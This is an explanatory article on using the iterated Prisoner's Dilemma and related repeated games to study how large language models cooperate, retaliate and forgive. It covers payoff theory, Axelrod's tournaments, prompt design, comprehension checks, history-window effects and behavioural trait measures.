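# The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma as a behavioural test for large language model agents

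## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and why it is used to study language models

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Social scientists have used the game for decades as a simple model of situations in which two parties acting in their own interest leave both worse off. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play many rounds and see the outcome of each round before the next, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

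Since about 2023, some researchers have used a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as one of the two players. They describe the rules in text, ask the model for a move, report what the other player did, and ask again. The opponent may be a short computer program, another model or a person. The researchers try to infer from the moves how the model treats others: whether it starts by cooperating, defects in response to a defection, returns to cooperation afterwards, or exploits a partner who never retaliates. How much they can infer depends on the payoffs for each available move.

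### The payoffs

The table gives the points that a player earns in one round for each combination of moves.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Player defects** | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

The customary payoffs are 5 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T), 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation (R), 1 for the punishment of mutual defection (P) and 0 for the "sucker's" payoff (S). Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) gave these values to three language models in *Nicer Than Humans*, one of the more careful studies of this kind.

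Any four payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. The repeated game usually also requires 2R > T + S. Without this condition, two players could do at least as well as steady cooperators by taking turns exploiting each other. With the customary values, turn-taking earns each player (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

In a single round, defection is the best move whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is also best when a player is unsure what the other will do. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q points on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, which is at least one point.

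Different payoffs don't change that conclusion, but they do change how much a player gains by defecting. Akata, Schulz and colleagues used payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). In their game, a player loses 5 points by cooperating with a defector and 2 by cooperating with a cooperator. With the customary payoffs, the losses are 1 and 2. A model therefore gains much more by defecting against a defector in Akata and colleagues' game than in Fontana and colleagues' game, and comparisons of cooperation rates across the two studies should allow for this.

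### Known and unknown endings

Repetition does not by itself make cooperation rational. Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round 99, and nothing they do then can change it, so they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two rational players who follow it defect in every round and earn 100 points each, whereas they would have earned 300 each by always cooperating.

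The argument for always defecting holds only if both players are rational and each counts on the other's rationality. It fails, for example, against Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over 100 rounds against Tit for Tat, constant defection earns 5 + 99 = 104 points, constant cooperation earns 300, and cooperating in every round but the last earns 302.

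Studies of language models often tell the models in advance how many rounds they will play. Fontana and colleagues told them the game would last 100 rounds, and Akata and colleagues told them ten. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defecting in every round is the equilibrium policy in their game, meaning that neither player could gain by departing from it alone. A model that always defects in such a game may be showing something like selfishness, or it may be reproducing a textbook answer, and its moves would be the same in either case.

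Cooperation can hold up when nobody knows which round will be the last. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another round follows; the game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Suppose the other player uses Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates with Grim Trigger can expect

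R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once. After that the other player defects for good, so the best available payoff is P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

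Delaying the defection does not change the comparison, because the expected future is the same from every round. At a continuation probability of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14, but at 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3. With the payoffs that Akata and colleagues chose, the threshold would be 0.4.

Grim Trigger has the harshest punishment possible, and milder strategies need a higher δ to sustain cooperation. Tit for Tat punishes a single defection for one round. A player who defects once against it and then cooperates again gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, instead of 3 and 3. This is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, that is, if δ is at least two thirds.

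A continuation probability above the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any continuation probability, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, wrote that cooperation based on reciprocity can be stable if the "shadow of the future" is long enough.

Experimenters can test whether a player follows this theory by varying the continuation probability and checking whether cooperation rises with it, as it often does in people. Akata and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and found that its play did not change with the continuation probability or in the last round of games with a known end. They suggest that GPT-4 may lack a mechanism for backward induction and long-term planning. The lack of response to the continuation probability is the better evidence for this, because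 a player already defecting in round 9 has no reason to change its move in round 10.

### Standard strategies and Axelrod's tournaments

A strategy is a rule that sets the next move, or the probability of each move, for any history of play. Fontana and colleagues chose the strategies below because together they cover more than 75% of the samples in three earlier studies of human players.

| Strategy | First move | Later moves |
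|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Random | Either, with equal chance | Either, with equal chance |
| Tit for Tat | Cooperate | Copy the other player's last move |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | Defect | Copy the other player's last move |
| Grim Trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then always defect |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Usually cooperate | Repeat the last move if it earned T or R, otherwise switch |

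They also used a biased version of Random that cooperates with a fixed probability other than one half. Always Cooperate, Always Defect and the random players are unresponsive opponents, because the model's moves don't affect theirs. Tit for Tat, its suspicious variant, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay Lose-Shift are responsive.

Strategies can be hard to tell apart from a record of moves, even when their definitions differ clearly. Against an opponent that defects only in round 3, Tit for Tat defects in round 4 and then returns to cooperation, while Grim Trigger defects from round 4 onward. Win-Stay Lose-Shift also defects from round 4 onward, because it switches to defection after earning S in round 3 and then keeps defecting while that earns T. Its moves differ from Grim Trigger's only if the opponent defects again, in which case Win-Stay Lose-Shift earns P and switches back to cooperation while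 Grim Trigger keeps defecting. The opponents a player meets therefore affect what an experimenter can learn about it.

Much of the vocabulary for describing players comes from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, for which he recruited mainly experts in game theory to submit decision rules. The Axelrod library is a software package that reimplements many of these rules, and its *Overview of strategies* lists fourteen entries and a random program. According to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, each entry played every other entry, itself and the random program in games of exactly 200 moves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, came first. *More Effective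 Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament, which Tit for Tat also won, although the 62 entrants could study the earlier results and design around them.

Tit for Tat won the tournaments on total score, even though it can never outscore the opponent it is playing. It defects only in response to a defection, so it can at best tie. Over 200 moves against Always Defect, it loses by 199 points to 204. Its high total came from reaching mutual cooperation, worth 600 points a game, with a large share of the other entries.

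Three traits account for this. A *nice* player is never the first to defect, so it does not provoke a partner that would have kept cooperating. A *retaliatory* player answers an unprovoked defection at once, which makes exploitation unprofitable. A *forgiving* player cooperates again once the other side does, so that one defection does not ruin the rest of the game for both players. Axelrod concluded from the first tournament that even a self-interested player has reason to cooperate for as long as the other side does and to be somewhat forgiving. A strategy that lacks one of these traits can do badly. Always Cooperate is nice and forgiving but does not retaliate, so a defector scores 5 points against it in every round. Grim Trigger is nice and retaliatory but not forgiving, so one stray defection ends all cooperation. Suspicious Tit for Tat is not nice because it opens with a defection.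 When it plays Tit for Tat, the two take turns defecting until the end, and each finishes a 200-move game with 500 points instead of 600.

No strategy outperforms all others in every setting, as Fontana and colleagues note, so the tournaments did not show that Tit for Tat is the best strategy. The ranking depends on which strategies enter, and Always Defect would have won easily in a field made up mostly of unconditional cooperators. For research on language models, the tournaments' lasting contribution is the three traits, which describe a player's conduct independently of its score.

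### The case for using the game on language models

Language models already interact repeatedly with people and with one another, so Akata and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how the models behave in repeated interactions. They propose using the methods of behavioural game theory, which compares how people actually play with how rational, self-interested players would. Fontana and colleagues add a reason specific to language models. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a model's play may reflect social norms and values in that writing, and a reliable test of how it plays could help in auditing models.

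The computer scientist Steve Phelps and the psychologist Yvan Russell came to the game through the debate about the risks of advanced AI. In an early draft of *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics* (2023), they observe that many of the scenarios in that debate are zero-sum contests, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the more capable side wins. Many real interactions are not zero-sum, and in those the most ruthless or cleverest player does not necessarily come out ahead. It therefore matters whether a model can reciprocate cooperation, especially now that anyone can turn a language model into an autonomous agent at very little cost.

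The advocates' practical arguments start with control. Akata and colleagues describe their material as "tightly controlled and theoretically well-understood games", and the experimenter does decide the payoffs, the opponent's moves and every word the model receives. In the 2023 preprint of the study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues gave the models bare payoffs and called the two options F and J, so that loaded words would not steer the choice. Fontana and colleagues were less strict and labelled the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", which have moral connotations.

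The best replies are also known, which is rare in the study of social behaviour. A conversation about ethics, for example, has no comparable benchmark. Against an unresponsive opponent, defection earns more in every round, however long the game, so we can calculate exactly how much each cooperative move loses, which is between one and two points with the customary payoffs. Against Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger, cooperation earns more if enough rounds lie ahead. Fontana and colleagues used this knowledge when designing their prompts. They set a model against Always Defect and reasoned that it ought to defect once it had seen enough of the opponent's moves. If it did not, something was probably wrong with how they had presented the history.

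A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can show whether a model cooperates with a stranger, but testing whether it retaliates or forgives requires repeated rounds, because both are responses to earlier moves. To test this, Akata and colleagues wrote an opponent that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later one. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, so it would have looked cooperative in a one-round game, but it never cooperated with this opponent again.

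Experiments on models are also cheap, and they avoid the problem that people remember one game when they play the next. A model starts afresh whenever the experimenter clears its text, so the same "participant" can play under every condition without carry-over, as Phelps and Russell (2025) point out in *The machine psychology of cooperation*. They created 450 participants, each a particular combination of assigned role and wording. Each participant played four kinds of opponent three times, on each of three versions of GPT-3.5 and at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 72 games per participant and 32,400 in all. By comparison, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people to play against GPT-4 and paid each of them £3 plus a bonus. The large number of model games calls for some caution, because repeating a game with one model and one prompt gives a precise estimate of how that model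 responds to that prompt, but doesn't sample a population as recruiting more people does.

Finally, researchers can compare the models' moves with decades of data on human players. People cooperate more often than self-interest alone would predict, and Phelps and Russell take this as a sign that social norms strongly shape human behaviour.

In this field, a norm means a rule of conduct inferred from a model's choices under known conditions, such as "cooperate first, and stop for good after one defection". Phelps and Russell's draft describes norms differently, as a shared understanding of acceptable behaviour that a group can enforce through social sanctions, but a log of moves contains no group and no shared understanding. Defining a norm as an inferred rule requires no view about what goes on inside the model. Phelps and Russell hold that GPT has no mind of its own, but they still study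 its output as behaviour, and compare their approach to behaviourist psychology, which confined itself to what it could observe. A rule inferred from the game may not describe the model's conduct outside it.

### Weaknesses of the early studies

Early studies produced conflicting results. Some researchers found models more cooperative than people, while Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 unforgiving. Fontana and colleagues attribute the conflict to four design weaknesses, and judge that every earlier study they reviewed had at least one.

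Many researchers did not check that the model had understood the game. Unlike most tests, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no wrong answers to expose a misunderstanding, because any sequence of moves is a possible way to play. A model that has misread the payoffs or lost track of who defected still leaves a record that looks like a strategy. Asking the model to explain its move is not a reliable check, because a model that has not grasped the rules can make up a plausible reason afterwards. Fontana and colleagues count the preprint by Akata and colleagues among the studies that took comprehension for granted. This is a little harsh, because Akata and colleagues had considered that GPT-4 might have missed the pattern in its opponent's play. They told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 then defected in every round. They also varied the labels, the order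 of the options and the units of payment. These checks make it less likely that GPT-4 overlooked what its opponent was doing, but they do not directly test whether it could state the payoffs for each pair of moves.

The games were also short. Akata and colleagues used ten rounds, and Phelps and Russell used six. Fontana and colleagues have evidence that this is too few, at least for some models. Against Always Defect, Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 took roughly five to ten rounds to settle into steady defection, and GPT-3.5 took considerably longer. An experimenter who stops after six or ten rounds may therefore record little besides this opening phase and mistake it for a general tendency.

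Several researchers assigned the model a persona before play began. Phelps and Russell, for example, told GPT-3.5 that it was a "ruthless equities trader" or a "selfless philanthropist". Fontana and colleagues object that such instructions push the answers towards a predetermined result and hide the model's baseline behaviour. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers a model's disposition from its moves, but Phelps and Russell were testing whether a model can turn a description of a character into matching conduct. They also doubt that a baseline exists. In their view, a model has no intrinsic character, and even the familiar "helpful assistant" typically comes from text that somebody placed before the conversation. Their results are compatible with both positions. The control group, which received neutral instructions or none, played much like the group told to be cooperative. A model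 without a persona is still subject to other influences, but it provides the reference point needed to separate the effect of the instruction from the model's tendency.

The remaining weakness is that some researchers reported mainly how often the model cooperated. Phelps and Russell used the cooperation rate as their only measure of play in the repeated game. Very different strategies can produce the same rate. A player that cooperates in five rounds out of ten may have been playing Grim Trigger against an opponent that first defected in round 5, playing Tit for Tat against an opponent that alternated between defecting and cooperating, or choosing at random. Distinguishing these cases requires the order of both players' moves, which an average over the whole game omits.

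Fontana and colleagues designed their study to avoid all four faults by questioning the models on the rules and the history, playing 100 rounds, assigning no personas, and measuring traits such as niceness and forgiveness alongside the cooperation rate. But they kept two simplifications. They announced the number of rounds, so the backward-induction argument still applies. Also, apart from the Always Defect player they used to tune the prompt, the opponents in the main experiment chose moves with fixed probabilities, so a model could retaliate or forgive but could not change how its opponent would treat it.

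## Writing the game into a prompt and checking that the model understands it

A language model has no information about the game except the text it receives. It keeps no memory from one request to the next, so the researcher has to resend the rules and the record of play for every move. Anything in that text can affect the model's moves, including details the researcher regards as mere presentation.

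Fontana and colleagues published their full prompt, which has three parts. The first gives the rules, the length of the game and the objective, and never changes. The second contains the record of play and changes every round. The third is a request for a move in a fixed format.

### Rules, payoffs and labels

Fontana and colleagues opened the prompt by stating that player A and player B are playing "a multi-round game" and that each chooses "Cooperate" or "Defect" at the same time. The next four sentences give both players' points, one sentence for each combination of moves. The researchers never named the Prisoner's Dilemma or gave any information about who or what player B was. They wrote about player A in the third person and asked which action player A should play, so the model was, strictly speaking, advising a player. Its answers might have differed if they had addressed it as "you".

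Leaving out the game's name does little to disguise it. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" together with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are standard in textbooks, and a model trained on those textbooks may reproduce what they recommend. A prompt can instead use meaningless labels, as Akata and colleagues did with F and J, or a cover story. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an investment game in which each player backs "project green" or "project blue". If both choose green, each gets 5 points, and if both choose blue, each gets 3. If they differ, the player who chose blue gets 7 and the other gets 2. Green is cooperation, blue is defection, and T, R, P and S are 7, 5, 3 and 2. In experiments with people, such a story is meant to stop them from picking an option because it makes them look cooperative.

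The newer models in the study recognised the game despite the cover story. When de Melo and colleagues asked them to explain their moves, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all described them as tit-for-tat, a term that does not appear in the description of the investment game. A cover story may still remove the moral weight of the word "cooperate", but a researcher who uses one cannot assume that the problem is new to the model.

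### The objective

Fontana and colleagues told the model that each player should aim to collect as many points as it can "in the long run". This partly sets the behaviour the researcher wants to measure, although some such instruction may seem necessary because points have no value for a model in themselves. A model that defects against a partner that always cooperates may be willing to exploit others, or it may only be doing what the researcher asked, since defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. Cooperation with such a partner is more informative, because the model is then giving up points despite the instruction.

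The words "in the long run" also matter, because they encourage patience. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told their models to aim for long-term cumulative rewards to make short-sighted defection less likely. That was reasonable for their question, which was how memory affects cooperation, but it would be a poor choice in a study of how cooperative a model is by default.

An experiment with a different game suggests how large these effects can be. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave each of six players 40 units and let them put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, there was a chance, which the researchers varied, that all the players would lose whatever they had kept. When that chance was zero, contributing cost the player money and helped nobody. With neutral wording and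 no stated goal, four of the five models contributed anyway. Huynh and colleagues then added a sentence telling the player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution out of 40 when there was no risk.

| Model | No stated goal | Own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
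| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks excessively generous in the first column and coldly rational in the second. Huynh and colleagues point out that they tried only one phrasing and had no matching condition in which the group's payoff was the goal, so they can't say whether the models responded to having any explicit goal or to having a selfish one. Either way, a cooperation rate means little unless it is reported with the exact objective, and running the game both with and without an objective would be better still.

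Some researchers also describe a reward in the prompt. De Melo and colleagues told the models that their points would become tickets for a $30 lottery, because they had told human players the same in an earlier study. A lottery gives people a financial incentive, but it had no consequences for the models.

### The length of the game

Fontana and colleagues told the model the current round number and that the game would last 100 rounds, so the model could always work out how many remained and reason backwards from the end.

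The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) makes the ending even more prominent by stating before every move how many rounds remain. It also names the game and suggests that the model consider strategies "like Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect". A model that then plays Tit for Tat may have taken the idea from the prompt. Such a prompt is suitable for testing how well a model can play with help, but it's a bad way to find out what the model does without suggestions.

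Other researchers conceal when the game will end. In the experiments for *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model was told only that there was "a good chance" of another round. Liu and colleagues stated a figure, typically a 99% chance of continuing. A figure is more useful because it can be compared with theory, and 99% is far above the threshold for cooperation with Grim Trigger. One model might interpret "a good chance" as 60% and another as 95%, and 60% is too low for Tit for Tat to deter a single defection.

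### The record of play and the answer

Fontana and colleagues listed both players' moves and points for each recent round. Below the list, they gave totals for how often each player had chosen each action and how many points each had collected. In their published example, the current round is round 7 and the list covers rounds 2 to 6. The totals add up to five moves per player, although six rounds have passed, so they evidently cover only the listed rounds. If the totals in the actual games worked the same way, a model had no information about anything that happened before the listed rounds, including who defected first.

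The record also leaves out the reasons the model gave for its earlier moves. A person who defects once in round 12 to test the other player will remember in round 13 that it was a test, but the model would see only a defection in the list.

Listing both players' scores could also lead a model to treat the game as a contest and defect to catch up. In the published example, A has 7 points and B has 12. Being behind doesn't matter to a player who only wants as many points as possible. Tit for Tat never finishes ahead of its opponent, so a model that tries to win each match will abandon the kind of play that did best in Axelrod's tournaments.

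Finally, the third part of the prompt asks for an action and then a reason. Language models produce text from left to right, so a model that answers immediately chooses its move before it writes the reason. The reason therefore cannot have influenced the move, and is at best a guess about why the model chose it. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* asks for reasoning first.

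A model can play very differently when it reasons before choosing than when it chooses first. Liu and colleagues compared models that reasoned before choosing with the same models giving only their choice. With 80 past rounds shown, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first, in the game where its gap was widest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same history length, it cooperated in every round even when it reasoned first, so the size of the effect depends on the game. De Melo and colleagues were wary of this problem with their older models, so they asked for explanations in games run separately from the main ones. With the newer models, they asked for an explanation of every decision. The order should matter less for reasoning models, which work through the problem before writing any of the formatted answer.

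### Questions about the rules and the record

To check whether the models understood all this, Fontana and colleagues replaced the request for a move with a question from one of three groups.

| Group | Subject of the questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Highest and lowest payoffs, permitted actions, payoffs for each pair of moves | What is the lowest payoff A can get in one round? |
| Past rounds | Number of the current round, each player's move and points in a given round | Which action did A play in round 5? |
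| Totals | How often each player chose each action, each player's points so far | What is B's total payoff? |

They asked the models these questions in every round of 100-round games against an opponent that chose at random. In round 50, for instance, they asked about each of the 49 earlier rounds. Their description of the method mentions three such games, but their chart captions give 100, so it is unclear how many games the results are based on. For most questions, accuracy was between 80% and 100%.

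The questions were most useful for finding faults in the prompt. An early version contained no totals, so Llama 2 had to count the moves and add up the points from the list, which it did badly. Once Fontana and colleagues put the totals into the prompt, its answers were almost perfect. This is a sensible fix if the aim is to make sure the model has the information. However, a model can now answer questions about the totals by copying a number, so they no longer test whether it can count.

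Other changes to the prompt, such as adding "Let's think step by step", did not raise Llama 2's accuracy, though that phrase often helps models with arithmetic and logic. Fontana and colleagues say they relied only on experience and instinct when revising the prompt. They tuned it on Llama 2 alone and kept it for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 because both scored highly with it.

An accuracy of 80% leaves room for serious errors in play. A model playing Tit for Tat that misreads the other player's last move one time in five would defect in about 20% of rounds against a partner that always cooperates. An experimenter would mistake these misreadings for unprovoked attacks. The average accuracy over all past rounds doesn't show whether this happens, because a model may read the latest round well and distant ones badly. Researchers who want to measure retaliation should therefore report accuracy for the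 latest round separately.

Perfect answers do not prove that a model understands the game either. Huynh and colleagues asked their five models eight questions about the rules at three points in each of 150 games, and all 3,600 answers were correct. They note that every answer was a number printed in the prompt, so the result shows that the models could read the rules but not that they could use them. They therefore added a question that required the models to calculate which plan leaves a player with more on average, contributing 2 units every round and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it. The first plan guarantees 20 units. The second leaves an average of 36 if the risk of losing everything is 10%, and 4 if it is 90%.

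Claude Haiku 4.5 answered this correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 84%, Grok 4.20 46% and Qwen3-235B 33%. But the three models that answered well hardly changed their play. The players who had answered the questions contributed 20.1 units on average at the low risk and 20.3 at the high risk. This shows that a model's correct answer about payoffs is a poor guide to its next move. It doesn't prove that the models failed to apply what they had worked out, because, as Huynh and colleagues acknowledge, a very cautious player might knowingly contribute for the sake of safety at both risk levels.

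Experimenters could easily add a question of this sort to a Prisoner's Dilemma study, such as how many points A would score over ten rounds against Tit for Tat by always defecting, and how many by always cooperating. With the usual payoffs, the answers are 14 and 30. A model that gets this wrong has not understood why repetition matters, even if it can state the payoffs correctly.

### How many past rounds to show

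Fontana and colleagues also had to decide how much of the record to include, so they had Llama 2 play 100 rounds against Always Defect with records of different lengths. They treated its average cooperation over the last ten rounds as the level at which it had settled.

Llama 2 settled into defection at first, whether the prompt showed the full record or only the ten most recent rounds. It kept defecting to the end when it saw only ten rounds, but with the full record it soon began to cooperate again. From about round 50 onwards it cooperated every time, although its opponent had never cooperated, and each of those moves lost it a point. The length of the record made no difference to Llama 3, which kept defecting, or to GPT-3.5, which went on cooperating in roughly a fifth of rounds.

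This 2024 result concerns models that were soon out of date, so Llama 2's odd return to cooperation is no reason to expect the same of current models. Fontana and colleagues' response to it deserves more attention. They used a window of ten rounds for the rest of the study because it gave "the expected outcome", defection.

There is a case for this, since a model that has been told to collect points and cooperates with Always Defect is failing at the task. But Fontana and colleagues offer two possible causes for Llama 2's behaviour. It may have had difficulty extracting useful information from a long text, which would be a failure of comprehension, or it may have preferred positive words such as "cooperate", which is close to the kind of tendency the study was meant to measure. The shorter window suppressed the behaviour whatever its cause.

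The choice also affected the main results. Fontana and colleagues then tested the models against random opponents with different rates of cooperation, and an opponent with a rate of zero is the same as Always Defect. Llama 2's low cooperation against the least cooperative opponents is therefore partly a result of the tuning. The results for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 don't have this problem, because the window did not change how they played.

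A safer procedure would be to choose the window length by how well the model answers the comprehension questions, before looking at any moves. If a model shown 90 rounds can still report what happened in round 3, the researcher has no good reason to shorten the record. If the model passes at several lengths, the researcher can report its play at each.

More recent evidence suggests that this would be worth doing. Liu and colleagues had seven open models play against copies of themselves in games of up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one round. Mistral 7B's cooperation rate fell modestly, from 96.9% with two rounds visible to 85.3% with 80. GPT-OSS-20B's fell much further, from 92.1% with two rounds to 84.9% with three, 36.2% with five, 23.4% with ten and 20.6% with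 80. Whether a researcher called this model cooperative or hostile would therefore depend on whether they had shown it three rounds or ten.

Liu and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and in self-play one defection can set off a chain of others because both players are reacting. Still, a longer record led to more defection, the opposite of the effect in Llama 2, so there is no general rule for correcting for the window. To separate the length of the record from its contents, they kept 80 rounds on display in the Trust Game, another repeated game, but replaced most of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, which suggests that the cause was the record of past defections rather than the length of the text alone.

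A short window can also misrepresent a random opponent. An opponent that cooperates 70% of the time will show five or fewer cooperative moves in about 15% of ten-round windows. A model that defects after seeing such a window may be judging its opponent accurately on the evidence it has. If the prompt showed 50 rounds, the same opponent would almost never appear to cooperate in half of them or fewer.

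### The harmony game

Questions test what a model can report about a game, while a control game tests whether the payoffs affect its choices. De Melo and colleagues created such a control by changing the points to those of a harmony game and keeping the green and blue projects, the opponents and the rest of the format. The table gives the points a player earns.

| | The other player chooses green | The other player chooses blue |
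|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses green** | 8 | 7 |
| **Player chooses blue** | 7 | 3 |

Green now earns 1 point more than blue if the other player chooses green, and 4 points more if the other player chooses blue. If the other player chooses green with probability q, green's expected advantage is 4 − 3q, which is always at least 1 point, so nothing about the opponent should affect the choice. A model that responds to the payoffs will cooperate with everyone here, even if it defects against the same opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that copies its partner, or defects against anyone with a bad reputation whatever the payoffs, will behave much the same in both games.

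Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played five games against each of 18 versions of the opponent, which differed in reputation, strategy and facial expression. Cooperating, by choosing green, was always the better move, but the models cooperated only about 60% of the time on average, and their choices varied with all three of the opponent's traits. The models had all scored 100% on a quiz before play that included the rules of the game, so the quiz had not revealed the problem. Claude 3.5 explained one defection by claiming that blue would guarantee it at least 7 points, but blue earns only 3 if the other player also chooses it. The models mostly cooperated with generous opponents, but de Melo and colleagues suspect that they were matching the opponent's moves and had not noticed that green was always better.

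This casts doubt on whether those three models were retaliating prudently when they defected against hostile opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their play in the harmony game suggests that they might have defected even if retaliation only lost them points.

Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 100% of the time. An unconditional cooperator would get the same score, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma these models cooperated in only about 18% of rounds with opponents scripted to exploit them, so they evidently distinguished the two games. The sample was small, with one game per model for each version of the opponent. If we treat the 18 games as independent, a perfect record is statistically compatible with a model that defects at least once in up to about 15% of such games.

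De Melo and colleagues also repeated the test with the models' reasoning effort at its lowest setting. They recorded a single defection, by Claude 4.6 in round 5 against an opponent that had chosen blue four times in a row. Claude explained that switching to blue might push the opponent towards green. The switch lost Claude 4 points, but it would have gained 1 extra point in each later round in which the opponent chose green. With 15 rounds left, the gains could have exceeded the loss if the opponent had responded. A rare defection in a harmony game is therefore not necessarily a misunderstanding, although this can hardly explain a defection rate of 40%.

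The improvement may not come from reasoning alone, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in training data, size and safety tuning. De Melo and colleagues think part of the ability may come from training, since the newer models play almost perfectly even at low effort. Six open models, including "thinking" versions of Kimi and Qwen, all fell short of full cooperation. A researcher can't assume that a model will pass because it is recent or because it reasons.

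De Melo and colleagues call the perfect scores "an initial, encouraging signal" but do not regard them as conclusive evidence of deep understanding. They recommend harder tests, such as games with several equilibria or games in which one option is never worse than the other but only sometimes better. A model could also get a perfect score in the harmony game while ignoring the record of play, because green is best after any history. Researchers who want to interpret retaliation or forgiveness therefore still need the questions about past rounds.

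## Turning a record of moves into measures of behaviour

The record of a finished game is two columns of moves, one for each player, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The invented ten-round record below uses the usual payoffs and is long enough to show how the main measures work and where they conflict.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
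| **Model** | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| **Opponent** | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| **Model's points** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model earns 26 points, and so does the opponent.

### The cooperation rate

The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a player cooperates, here 7/10 = 0.7 for the model. Fontana and colleagues repeated each 100-round game 100 times. For each round, they calculated the share of the 100 games in which the model cooperated, then averaged these shares over all the rounds. Plotting the shares for each round shows whether the model's cooperation changed as the game went on.

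In the example, both players have a cooperation rate of 0.7, but they behave differently. In rounds 2 and 5, the opponent defected after mutual cooperation. The model defected only in rounds that followed a defection by the opponent. Neither the cooperation rate nor the score shows this difference.

### Five traits

Fontana and colleagues therefore also scored each game on five traits. Three correspond to Axelrod's nice, forgiving and retaliatory players. The other two are troublemaking, the tendency to defect unprovoked, and emulation, the tendency to copy the opponent's last move. The table applies the traits to both players in the example, where N is the number of rounds.

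| Trait | Score | Model | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 1 if the player is not the first to defect, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forgiving | Returns to cooperation that the player forgives ÷ all such returns by the other player | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Retaliatory | Reactions ÷ provocations | 3/3 | Undefined |
| Troublemaking | Unprovoked defections ÷ occasions for one | 0/7 | 3/7 |
| Emulative | Copied moves ÷ (N − 1) | 9/9 | 3/9 |

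A provocation is a defection by the other player in the first round or right after a round in which the player cooperated. The opponent provoked the model in rounds 2, 5 and 6, and the model defected in the next round each time, so its retaliatory score is 3/3. The model never provoked the opponent, so the opponent's score is 0/0 and we can't tell from this game whether the opponent would have retaliated.

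Fontana and colleagues count an occasion for troublemaking whenever the other player cooperated in the previous round. The table also counts the opening move as an occasion. Otherwise, a player that defected in all ten rounds against a constant cooperator would have ten defections over nine occasions, a score of 10/9.

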